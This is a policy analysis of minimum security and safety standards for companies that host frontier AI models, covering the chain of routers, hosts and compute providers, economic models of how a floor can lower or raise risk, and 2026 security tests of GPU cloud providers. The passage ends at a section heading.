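# Minimum safety and security standards for companies that host frontier AI models

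## Who hosts frontier models and what a minimum standard asks of them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on tens of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and then need large numbers of the same chips to answer users' requests. Most frontier developers rent their chips from compute providers, the companies that own or operate them, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates of who owns the world's AI hardware by the research institute Epoch AI.

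Developers that rent hardware entrust a good deal to the companies that supply it. A trained model consists of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone who rents enough hardware can then host these open-weight models for any purpose. A government worried about theft or misuse may therefore want to set a minimum standard, or floor, for security or conduct that suppliers must legally meet. It then has to decide which suppliers the standard covers, because "host" can mean several kinds of company that see and control different things.

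### The path of one request

When a programmer's coding tool sends a question to an open-weight model, the request may first go to a router such as OpenRouter, which offers many models through one account and forwards each request to a company able to serve it. That company, the model host, runs the model and sells access to it. The host often rents its machines from a compute provider, which may in turn lease space in someone else's data centre. The chips may belong to yet another company that finances or leases them.

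Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and cloud computing, came across much of this chain by accident while testing GPU clouds (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*). At one neocloud, a newer type of cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs, they found that another tenant was a prominent seller of open-weight models. The seller served the public through OpenRouter and its own accounts. At another provider, they could see the customers of resellers who had rented the underlying GPUs.

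Only the programmer knows what the question is for. The router handles the account, the prompt and the answer, and it can close the account or send the traffic elsewhere, but it does not control the weights. The model host has the fullest view. It processes the prompts, chooses the filters and can refuse a single request, but it may know very little about the person asking because its customer is the router. Resellers can further reduce what the host knows about that person. Shadow APIs, which resell closed models without disclosing how they reach them, do this deliberately.

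The compute provider looks at the same activity from outside. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what compute providers could do for AI regulators, sorted the information available to these companies into layers:

- Names, payment details and internet addresses, which providers already collect and which customers can often fake.
- Billing data: how many chips of which type, for how many hours. A customer can hardly falsify these.
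- Power use and traffic between machines, which a customer can disguise only at some cost in performance.
- How hard each individual chip is working, which some providers record.
- The customer's code and data, which providers by design cannot normally inspect.

A compute provider can switch a customer off. It cannot usually switch off one conversation, because it does not see conversations. The data-centre owner, further down, controls doors, guards and electricity, and a chip owner who merely leases out hardware has a contract and perhaps a right to take the hardware back. As one moves down the chain the view of the end user gets worse and the available sanctions get blunter. (All this assumes that the machines keep tenants apart as intended, which at some neoclouds they did not.)

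### Three ways to host a model

A developer can sell a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, through the platform of a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the few very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A business that already has an account with one of them can buy access to the model there. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that the developer may lack operational control over the computers involved, to the point that it could not move them to its own research. Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales, then pays for the computing capacity and a share of revenue on top. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computers. Because the company that sells a model can be different from the company that runs it, a rule that binds only developers may not cover the machines that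 store the weights.

A developer can also rent bare machines. Ordinarily a compute provider keeps a layer of management software, called a hypervisor, between the customer and the hardware. In a bare-metal rental, the customer is responsible for all the software, while the provider, as Heim and colleagues describe it, keeps control of the network. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier developers choose bare-metal clusters, insist on designs in which nobody is trusted by default, and generally give the neocloud's staff no more than read-only access. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a newsletter analysis, describes multi-year deals in which one customer takes a whole site, the biggest of them for roughly 100,000 GPUs. In such a deal, the neocloud knows its customer well but almost nothing about the customer's users.

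When an independent host runs an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall the weights and may not know who is running them. The host is also much freer to choose its supplier than a company that trains models, for a reason that *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) works out in a cost model.

In a large training run, one broken machine can halt the whole job, and the developer loses the work done since the last saved copy. Under the analysts' assumptions, failures and downtime added about 21% to the cost of training at a middling neocloud, against about 6% at a good one. Failures matter less when serving a model to users. The model in their example fitted on a single server with eight GPUs, and when that server failed, software sent its requests to another. Even with eight hours allowed for each repair, the extra failures at the middling neocloud came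 to only about 0.5% of the cost. The failure rates are assumed, not measured, and a model spread over many servers would lose more. But the gap between training and serving is wide, which explains the analysts' remark that companies serving models can make good use of idle capacity from lower-tier providers worldwide.

A developer in the middle of a training run has strong commercial reasons to stay with a good supplier, but an independent host has far weaker ones. This difference matters a great deal for a minimum standard.

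### Few owners, many sellers

A few companies own most AI hardware, and their share is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In an earlier edition of this estimate, which put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, Epoch AI described OpenAI and Anthropic as depending almost entirely on them. Nanos and colleagues report that by August 2026 both developers were also renting from neoclouds.

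Many companies sell GPU cloud services. SemiAnalysis, which publishes a rating of these providers, tracked 124 in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025, including hyperscalers and marketplaces as well as neoclouds (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, 2025). The November edition rated 84 providers and estimated that they made up 95% of the market by volume, so the other 125 would share about 5%. Only 37 of the 84 earned one of the four recommended grades: one platinum, five gold, twelve silver and nineteen bronze (SemiAnalysis, *GPU Cloud Reviews*).

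A newer count is much higher. viabandwidth (2026), a company that runs a directory of GPU suppliers, listed 588 operators with capacity in 48 countries as of July 2026. It had confirmed from network evidence that 157 of them operate machines directly. The rest may include resellers, or companies it had not managed to verify. The difference between SemiAnalysis's 209 and this 588 is not a measure of growth, because the two counts used different methods and a directory company benefits from a long list. The counts do suggest that there is no agreement on which of the smallest companies belong in this market, so a regulator who wanted to contact every supplier would have trouble compiling a list.

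The suppliers are also spread across many countries. The additions to the SemiAnalysis rating in April 2026 included companies from the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Slovakia and South Korea, and a site in Malaysia. Among clusters of recent Nvidia chips, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 10,000 GPUs at Deutsche Telekom in Munich, 4,000 each at SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea, and about 1,000 at E2E Networks in India. A single supplier's owners and chips can be in different countries too. Ori, one of the clouds that Nanos and colleagues tested, had backing from Saudi Aramco and kept its chips in London and Dallas before passing to the investment firm Brookfield. Core42, an Emirati company, has machines in California, New York State and France, and does not rent its sites in the Emirates to customers from outside the country. A legislator has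 to choose whether a rule attaches to the company, the building, the chip or the customer, and for suppliers like these each choice would bind different parties.

The long tail of small providers matters more for running published models than for training frontier ones. Training a frontier model requires a supplier with tens of thousands of connected chips, and there are few of those. Running a published model may take only one server, so 5% of the market by volume is plenty for that purpose.

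### What counts as a minimum standard

A minimum standard prohibits companies from operating below a certain level of safety or security. For example, a rule might bar a company from renting GPUs to several customers at once unless an auditor has confirmed that the customers cannot reach one another's machines. A company that meets the standard can operate without asking permission, but it breaks the law if it falls short, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

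Under a licensing system, a supplier must apply for permission before it starts, and the authority can refuse or later withdraw that permission. Heim and colleagues mention the bank charter as a precedent, without which a US firm may not take federally insured deposits. Licences usually include minimum standards among their conditions, and licensing gives the regulator a list of suppliers that it otherwise lacks. But minimum standards can also exist without licensing.

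A disclosure duty requires a company to report information but not to change its conduct. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed owners of very large computing clusters, those above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with fast internal networks, to report the clusters' existence and location. An owner with poor security could comply just by reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Liability applies only after the damage. A court may order a careless host to pay, and that prospect may make hosts more careful, but this works only where the victim can trace the harm to a host that is within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay.

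The SemiAnalysis rating is an example of a minimum standard that is not legally binding. The analysts expect a basic security attestation from an outside auditor, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and a provider without one can be rated "not recommended". That provider can still rent out GPUs to customers who do not read the ratings or do not care about them.

The content of a floor is a separate matter from its legal form. A regulator may want suppliers to secure the facility and the weights, so that outsiders cannot steal a model or take over the machines. It may want them to check customers, the practice that banks call know-your-customer, or KYC: establishing who a customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it plans to do. Or it may want them to act on misuse, by refusing requests, suspending accounts or reporting to the authorities. People often discuss these together, as "safety requirements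 for the cloud". They fall on different companies depending on how the model is hosted:

| Arrangement | Who can secure the weights | Who can check the user | Who can stop one user's misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on a hyperscaler's platform | The hyperscaler, together with the developer | The hyperscaler, which holds the account | The hyperscaler or the developer, depending on their contract |
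| Developer on a neocloud's bare machines | The developer for software, the neocloud for building and network | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model at an independent host | Nobody, since the weights are public | The host, or the router in front of it | The host; its compute provider can only cut off the host entirely |

For the published models in the last row, securing the facility does nothing to keep them out of the wrong hands, although it still protects users' data and the machines. Only customer checks and action on misuse address dangerous use of these models, and those requirements fall on the companies with the least reason to stay under the rule.

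### The four roles

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies. Banks play a similar part in preventing money laundering, as do airlines in aviation security. They reasoned that each large provider serves several AI companies, already keeps detailed records and can physically withhold the computing power its customers need.

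As **securers**, providers would protect models and data against theft. For example, they would keep the firmware on their hardware patched and isolate each customer's resources from those of other customers. The authors judge that good current practice will keep out most opportunistic attackers if the customer also does its part. They think it is almost certainly inadequate against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hacking groups, so they want stronger standards for any provider whose infrastructure could train a frontier model.

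As **record keepers**, they would keep information such as which customer rented how many chips and for how long, and hand it over when the law requires. This is the easiest role because their invoices already contain most of this information.

As **verifiers**, they would check what customers say about themselves and their work. If a developer declares that it is training several small models and so falls below a reporting threshold, the provider would compare the declaration with actual use. It can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed in actual use, and the time. A customer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, performs about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. No single job run on those chips in that period could exceed this total,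 which is below the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the 2023 executive order required reports on training runs.

It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Researchers have trained classifiers on technical measurements from the machines, and one distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly generated the test data themselves on uniform set-ups, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high when the consequence is a false report to a regulator. A customer could also disguise the pattern, though this would make the work less efficient. Providers cannot determine finer details, such as which data went into a model, unless they read the customer's files or new privacy-preserving hardware methods mature.

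As **enforcers**, providers would withhold service, for example by refusing capacity above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Closing an account is routine, but in 2024 providers could not stop one model and leave the customer's other work running unless they looked into code or data.

The paper presents all this as a conceptual model, not a policy blueprint, and some of the limits it acknowledges matter for a minimum standard. Its definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, and so leaves out many of the model hosts described above, though it adds that the same roles could help if a government wished to regulate those services. When a developer owns its data centres or has close financial ties to its provider, whoever is meant to oversee the developer has a reason to overlook problems. The paper suggests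 inspections and whistleblower schemes for such cases. New duties also raise the cost of entry and may strengthen the hyperscalers, though the paper expects this effect to be small as long as the duties apply only to very large workloads.

A developer could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting a job among providers. They reply that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times the computing power of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer who wanted to keep every piece of the next one below it would need more than ten large suppliers, and would have trouble finding them, let alone coordinating them unnoticed. This argument is fairly good for training, but it doesn't apply to running an open-weight model that someone else has already trained. Each copy runs on its own, so a host can spread a hundred copies over a hundred suppliers with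 little loss.

Lastly, suppliers and customers can leave a country that imposes standards. Heim and colleagues expect that one country acting alone would push the riskiest projects towards places with less scrutiny. They don't estimate how readily the market would move, but they call for research on it.

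## How a minimum standard can lower or raise total risk

A minimum standard should make the worst suppliers safer. It may also make some of them close, or make their customers move to suppliers outside the law's reach. The next three calculations use illustrative numbers, not estimates, to show roughly how large these effects must be before they matter.

### One bad host among ten

Suppose ten hosts hold copies of the same closed model, and a thief needs only one copy. The chance of theft is 1% a year at nine of the hosts and 20% at the tenth. If the thefts are independent, the chance of no theft in a year is 0.99<sup>9</sup> × 0.80, or about 73%, so the chance of at least one is about 27%.

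If a regulator brings the tenth host down to 2%, the total falls to about 10%. If it instead halves the risk at each of the other nine, the total falls only to about 24%. Improving the weakest host reduces total risk far more than improving the other nine, which is the main reason to prefer a minimum standard to a policy that raises average security.

Closing the tenth host would lower the total risk further, to about 9%, the combined risk of the remaining nine. But the developer may replace it with a foreign host. If that host has a 30% yearly chance of theft, the total rises to about 36%, which is higher than with no rule.

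The calculation assumes that attackers don't react to changes in security. But attackers look for the easiest target, and after the tenth host improves they may turn to the others. If this raised the risk at all nine to 2%, the total would be about 18%, so the standard would still reduce total risk, but by about half as much. The calculation also assumes that thefts at different hosts are independent, which is doubtful. Hosts that run the same flawed software can lose their copies together. If the risk at each host is held fixed, this makes at least one theft less likely than the formula implies.

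The reasoning also applies only to theft. Misuse adds up across customers, so the damage a bad host does grows with its number of customers.

### Which suppliers leave

Some of the costs of meeting a standard, such as an auditor, a security officer and legal advice, are the same for a large company as for a small one. If these costs total F a year, a provider with revenue R and profit margin m earns mR before the rule and mR − F after it. A provider with revenue below F/m therefore loses money and sooner or later leaves the market. If F is $2 million and the margin is 10%, that threshold is $20 million. A provider with revenue of $15 million would go from a profit of $1.5 million to a loss of $500,000. For a provider with revenue of $2 billion, the same $2 million is 0.1% of revenue.

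Price increases can reduce this effect. If customers accept an increase of 5%, the provider keeps 15 cents on each dollar of its old revenue, and the line falls to about $13 million. Costs that grow with the business raise the line. If prices stay the same and checking customers takes a further 4% of revenue, the margin is 6% and the line rises to about $33 million. F should include only the cost that the standard adds, so a small host that already pays for audits may survive where a slightly larger and more careless one doesn't.

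The revenue line is not directly tied to risk, though. A host with excellent security and revenue of $10 million may have to close, while one with poor security and revenue of $100 million stays and improves. A provider can also leave only part of the market, for example by dropping one country or one product. Or it may ignore the rule and hope to avoid inspection, in which case the formula counts it as gone although it is still renting out machines.

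### Where the customers go

Let r<sub>0</sub> be the average risk per customer before the rule, r<sub>1</sub> the risk at hosts that comply with it, and r<sub>u</sub> the risk at unregulated hosts. If a share s of the customers moves to unregulated hosts, the new average is (1 − s)r<sub>1</sub> + s·r<sub>u</sub>. The rule has made things worse once this exceeds r<sub>0</sub>, which happens when

s > (r<sub>0</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>) / (r<sub>u</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>).

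With an original risk of 2%, a risk of 1% at compliant hosts and 4% at unregulated ones, the break-even share is one third.

The break-even share depends most on how risky the unregulated hosts are. If they are no worse than the average host was before the rule, the share is 100% and displacement cannot raise average risk. If their risk is 10%, the share is only one ninth of customers. Reducing risk at compliant hosts makes less difference. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% raises the break-even share from 33% to 43%.

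The formula treats all customers as equally dangerous, which is probably its worst fault when applied to misuse. Suppose the tenth of customers who most dislike showing identification account for half of the dangerous use. If they leave, the share entered in the formula should be one half, and the rule fails even though nine out of ten customers stayed. Some would-be abusers may also give up, which lowers total risk, but the formula doesn't account for this.

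SemiAnalysis estimates that small providers together hold 5% of the GPU cloud market. If they all closed and their customers moved to unregulated hosts, the displaced share would still be far below one third, so losing them would probably not undermine a rule against theft. It could undermine a rule against misuse if the people that rule targets are concentrated in that 5%. Banking and the resale of closed models offer some evidence of how readily such people move.

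### What a floor does to a market

Economists studied minimum standards long before companies rented out GPUs, mostly for doctors, food and consumer goods. Hayne Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* makes the classic argument for them. It considers a market in which sellers know the quality of what they offer and buyers don't. The blog Healthcare Economist explains that all sellers in this model must charge the same price, which reflects average quality. The better sellers also have better alternatives, so the best of them stay out of the market.

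An example with invented numbers shows how a minimum standard can help or hurt. Suppose the quality of 100 hosts is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers pay a price equal to the average quality on sale, and a host of quality q could earn q<sup>2</sup> by doing something else. Without a standard, the price is only 0.25, so every host above 0.5 leaves because it can earn more elsewhere. If the regulator bars the 20 hosts below 0.2, the price rises to about 0.43, which brings back about 15 better hosts. The market then has about 45 hosts instead of 50, but the total gain from trade is about 24% higher. If the standard is set at 0.5, only about 31 hosts remain, and the gain is about 19% lower than with no standard.

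According to Healthcare Economist, a low enough minimum standard always raises welfare in Leland's model, while a higher one has an uncertain effect. Leland is more guarded, claiming a gain in "a number of cases". Minimum standards work best where buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price, and quality is cheap to provide. Leland also expected an industry that writes its own standard to set it too high, which is a risk if the largest cloud companies help draft one for AI hosting.

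The effect of a minimum standard depends on what buyers know about quality and on how suppliers' opportunity costs vary with quality. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that markets generally work badly when buyers can't see quality. He also found that minimum standards are not always desirable if better suppliers have lower opportunity costs. *The welfare implications of minimum quality standards* (Bockstael 1984) showed that when buyers can see quality before they buy, a minimum standard reduces net benefits because it only removes choices. A frontier developer with its own security team is fairly close to Bockstael's informed buyer, while a start-up that rents one server is closer to Leland's uninformed buyer.

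*Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information* (Chambers and Weiss, 1990) argues that when quality is costly to produce and only the seller can observe it, the best policy never includes a minimum standard unless it closes the entire market. The best policy is a menu of quantities and payments that gives sellers a reason to reveal their quality truthfully. A low-quality seller can always produce a given quantity at lower cost than a high-quality one, so high-quality sellers can prove their quality only by selling less. The worst sellers must therefore sell at least as much as anyone else, which is impossible if a minimum standard excludes only them.

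This proof assumes that no third party, including the government and the courts, can verify quality. That assumption looks too strong for a host's technical security, since an outside tester can check whether one tenant can reach another's machine. It is more plausible for how carefully a host vets its customers.

A more general objection to floors is that they also keep prices up. Berk, who co-wrote a study of professional licensing, told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018) that markets adjust to charlatans through lower prices, and that driving them out "reduces competition and raises prices". This price adjustment works when the buyer bears the risk. But when thieves take a frontier model from a careless host, most of the harm may fall on people who were never its customers, and no discount compensates them. The case for a security floor therefore rests mainly on harm to outsiders,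 which Leland and his critics largely leave aside.

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) leaves out hidden information and models how rival firms respond to one another. Firms choose a quality, with higher quality requiring a larger fixed cost, and then compete on price. They prefer to differ in quality so they don't have to undercut each other. A minimum standard forces the low-quality firms to improve, which brings them closer to the high-quality firms and intensifies price competition. The high-quality firms then raise their own quality to regain some distance, even though they already met the standard. A well-chosen standard improves welfare even if nobody outside the market benefits, and Ronnen noted that outside benefits, such as those from safety products, strengthen the case for one.

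His optimism depends on firms competing on price. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) instead models firms that choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. In that model, even a mild minimum standard reduces total welfare. Mario Pezzino studied three identical firms that compete in this way and found that a minimum standard raised average quality but lowered domestic welfare when all three were domestic. Entry by foreign firms could reverse the loss.

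Both kinds of competition exist in AI hosting. Compute providers order chips long before they rent them out and then have to find customers for them, which looks more like Valletti's setting. Independent hosts that sell the same open-weight model through one router compete on price from day to day, which looks more like Ronnen's. A regulator who cares only about security might accept Pezzino's result of higher quality at an economic cost, as long as customers stay in the regulated market.

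Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987) found that imposing a minimum quality standard on a monopolist has an ambiguous effect on welfare because it may exclude some customers. In their model, these customers go without the product, but a customer who wants to run a published AI model can look for a host abroad.

### Rules that bind only some producers

Environmental economists call this problem leakage. A rule cuts pollution at the plants it covers, but some of that pollution reappears at plants it doesn't cover. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) modelled an industry in which a few large producers can influence prices, and simulated carbon rules for California's electricity sector. In the simulations, a rule that exempted out-of-state producers achieved about one third of the reductions of a rule covering all producers, at more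 than twice the cost per ton.

A leakage rate is the increase in emissions at exempt plants divided by the decrease at covered ones. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* derives simple formulas for this rate from an industry's characteristics. Its illustrative estimate for steel under the European Union's emissions trading system is 25–30% or much higher, unless environmental efficiency improves. At 30% leakage, a rule still reduces total emissions by 70 tons for every 100 tons it cuts at covered plants.

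Leakage can be measured the same way in hosting. In the earlier illustration, with risks of 2%, 1% and 4%, suppose that a tenth of the customers move. The covered hosts' contribution to risk falls by 1.1 percentage points, from 2 to 0.9, and unregulated hosts add 0.4, so leakage is 0.4/1.1, or about 36%. If a third of the customers move, which is the break-even share, leakage is 100%. In steel, leakage that high requires foreign steelworks to be far dirtier than domestic ones. A gap that large is easier to imagine in hosting, where an unregulated supplier might keep no customer records and leave its machines unpatched.

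A producer's exposure to foreign competition also depends on geography. Fowlie et al. (2012) studied Portland cement in the United States, where imports had recently passed 20% of the market. Cement producers compete in separate regional markets, and the landlocked ones are sheltered from imports. Companies that host AI models have less of this shelter, because prompts and answers cross borders far more cheaply than cement does. Customers who need fast responses, or whose contracts keep data in one country, have some reason to stay with a domestic host.

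### How a weak floor can lower safety

In all these cases, a minimum standard raises total risk only if someone leaves or escapes it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a standard can do harm even when everyone stays and complies.

Their model has two companies. A *generalist* develops a general-purpose AI model, and a *specialist* adapts it for a particular use. The product has two attributes, performance and safety, and each company can spend money to improve them. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist moves first and chooses how far to develop the model's performance and safety. The specialist sees these levels and can raise but not lower them. If either company abstains, both earn nothing.

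Laufer and colleagues proved their main results for a simpler game that contains only safety. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the *square* of what it adds, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones expensive. Call the generalist's level b<sub>0</sub> and the final level b<sub>1</sub>. With revenue split evenly and every other parameter set to 1, the payoffs are

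- generalist: ½b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>
- specialist: ½b<sub>1</sub> − (b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Without regulation, each company adds safety up to 0.25, the point beyond which adding more would cost more than it brings in. The product's safety level is then 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule causes its safety to fall to 0.4. The generalist can now spend nothing, since the law obliges the specialist to bring the product to 0.4 anyway. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit of 0.04. The generalist earns half of 0.4 with no costs, or 0.20, which is slightly better than 0.19.

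The effect of other floors follows from the same formulas:

| Floor | Generalist's level | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
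| 1.00 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the generalist, 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by contributing its usual share. A standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A standard between 0.5 and 2 raises safety, but the generalist contributes just enough to keep the specialist from abandoning the product, so the specialist makes no profit. Above 2, no product can meet the standard without a loss for one of the two, so neither takes part.

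Laufer and colleagues proved that some floor below the unregulated level of safety will backfire under any split that gives both companies some of the revenue, not just an even one. A floor at or above the unregulated level never backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the generalist takes more of the revenue. If it takes only one fifth, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.5.

When both companies face floors, as in the last row of the table, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. They could have agreed on these levels without a law, but the specialist moves last and would save money by adding less safety than it promised. The generalist knows this, so it adds less safety too. A law that binds both makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. In general, floors slightly above what each company would choose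 without regulation leave both better off.

Results are similar in the fuller game, which includes performance. Laufer and colleagues computed 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits, and found that floors backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist and were just below the unregulated level. In another example, with one generalist and three specialists in different fields, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a floor on the generalist removed the effect.

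This suggests that regulators should set the minimum standard above what covered companies already deliver. But a higher standard usually costs more to meet, so it drives out more small providers. The model doesn't include unregulated companies that customers could turn to, so it can't be used to balance these two dangers.

### How well developers and hosts fit the model

The closest match is a closed model on a hyperscaler's platform. The developer trains the model, then the hyperscaler adds its own controls and sells the result, and the two share revenue under a contract. If the law required only the hyperscaler to filter dangerous requests, and set the standard below what the two already achieve together, the developer might spend less on training the model to refuse them. But the developer can also sell the model directly and through other platforms, and careless training would hurt those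 sales too, which gives it a reason to keep training the model carefully.

The model fits theft less well. It assumes that the two companies' contributions to safety add up, so one company's work can replace the other's. Security against theft often depends mostly on the weaker contribution. For example, a developer's careful encryption doesn't help much if the host leaves the keys exposed. When safety depends on the weaker contribution, the developer can't use the host's minimum standard to make up for doing less itself, so the standard doesn't raise total risk in this way.

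Laufer and colleagues also assume that safer products earn more money. This is reasonable if safety means that a medical chatbot gives sound advice, but customers may pay much less for protection against a theft that would mainly hurt strangers. If safety earned nothing, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a minimum standard could not reduce their investment. The risk that a standard backfires is therefore greatest where the market already rewards safety.

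When a developer rents bare machines, the order of moves is roughly reversed, because the neocloud sets up its site and network before the developer adds its software. In the model's terms, the host is now the generalist. The worrying law would then be a weak one that binds only the *developer*, since the host could skimp and leave the developer to make up the difference. But the host usually charges by the hour and takes no share of the developer's revenue, and a large developer can write its security demands into the contract.

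An independent host that runs an open-weight model is very unlike the specialist. The developer published the weights without bargaining with the host and normally gets nothing from the host's sales. In the theoretical model, a generalist that gets no share of revenue invests nothing in safety, even without a rule. The developer must therefore have had other motives for any safety training it did, such as protecting its reputation, and a weak minimum standard for the host gives it no new reason to cut that training.

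## Security tests of 25 GPU cloud providers in 2026

The previous section's calculations used invented risks. Tests by SemiAnalysis are one of the few public sources of real evidence on how well compute providers protect their customers. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters that 25 providers had given them for the purpose. They published the security findings on 30 August, a few weeks before their full ratings.

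The article's title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, implies that most providers did badly, but the public part gives no failure rate for any particular check. Its evidence is individual cases, sometimes with a remark that "multiple providers" had the same fault.

### What separates one tenant from another

Cloud companies call their customers tenants. On many GPU clouds, each tenant has its own physical servers but shares the network, storage and control software with others. Where tenants rent GPUs on demand, several may share one server. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) explains which barriers must then keep tenants separate.

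The weakest barrier inside a server is a container, which bundles a program with the files it needs but shares an operating system with other containers. Flaws in the software that connects containers to GPUs can let a program escape, and it may then reach everything else on the server. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an intruder who escapes from a container inside it must still break out of the virtual machine. Patel and colleagues strongly advise against relying on containers alone, because new ways to escape them were being discovered nearly every month.

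Separation between servers depends on how the operator configures the network. Operators divide Ethernet networks into virtual networks so that one tenant's machines cannot contact another's. InfiniBand, a fast type of network that links the servers in many AI clusters, uses partition keys for this purpose and other keys to stop tenants from changing the network's settings. Patel and colleagues found little public documentation of these keys from Nvidia and little awareness of them in the industry.

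Operators also need a management network to restart or reinstall servers remotely, and control software such as Kubernetes to assign programs to servers. A tenant who gets into either can sometimes bypass the other barriers.

### What the analysts found

The analysts worked from a customer's position. They compared the software on each cluster with the minimum versions in public security bulletins, checked the settings, and in some cases wrote a program to prove that a fault was real. They looked only for faults that were already public, some of which had been public for more than three years.

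Outdated software was the most ordinary problem. At several providers, a test program escaped from its container through a flaw that had been public since 2025. Those containers ran inside virtual machines, which the analysts did not try to escape. In one comparison of four software versions, a provider with a bronze rating failed on all four while Microsoft Azure passed. But Azure's Nvidia driver was too old in other environments, so a good result for one product is weak evidence about another. Only a few providers had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the rest patched monthly or less often.

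Tenants could reach some management equipment. Open management networks were one of several ways the analysts could see information about other customers. The network card was a less obvious one. In many AI servers this card is a small computer that enforces the separation between tenants. By default it accepts commands from whoever administers the server, which in a bare-metal rental is the tenant. The analysts had checked only a few providers for this fault and found it on at least one server. Any changes a tenant makes to the card can remain after the provider wipes the server for the next customer.

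The analysts also found problems with network keys. On one cluster they could list 532 machines and other endpoints, whose names revealed who the other customers were. On another they could find 80 machines, although their own four could not reach one another properly. That provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before it was fully prepared and had left out a key. In an April 2026 update to the ratings, Nanos and colleagues had named FPT Smart Cloud, a Vietnamese company, and Ori for misconfigured keys.

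A third provider's monitoring dashboard mistakenly showed another customer's machine. After the provider corrected the display, the analysts found that the dashboard's access token could still read the logs and measurements of every tenant, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The exposed data the analysts list is mostly operating data, such as GPU usage and customers' project names. An intruder could learn a good deal from it, but exposing it is much less serious than exposing a model's weights.

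In the worst case, a provider ran many tenants on shared machines with software more than two years out of date, did not enforce its network rules, and left part of the control system open to the internet. The analysts built a working attack in an afternoon and used it to run their own program inside a second account they owned. These machines also hosted the seller of open-weight models mentioned earlier. Tenant isolation matters even for published models, because an attacker could have read the prompts of the seller's users and possibly changed the answers. If a coding tool carries out instructions without asking, a changed answer could run harmful commands on the user's computer.

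### How providers and vendors responded

Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and how to fix it. They allowed 90 days before publication, and no deadline ran out. The provider that had exposed the intelligence agency's data fixed the fault within a week, while the provider in the worst case took a few months and needed repeated reminders. The analysts have only a provider's written assurance that some of the repairs were made.

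When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their investors and their current and prospective customers about the faults. It considers the outcome positive for everyone in every case, though the providers may disagree. The marketing department of one company in the April update twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about visible endpoints, arguing that it could damage the brand and that engineers had since fixed the keys. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence and corrected the date of the test.

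The worst case involved vCluster, a program that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control system. Its maker replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had ignored documentation telling operators who need strong isolation to give each tenant separate machines. The company confirmed the main findings and said it had helped the provider move to a safer design before publication. It sells that design, which left testing only in August 2025. The provider's software was more than two years old, so the provider had probably built its cluster before the safer design existed and not updated it since.

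### Why large developers rent bare machines

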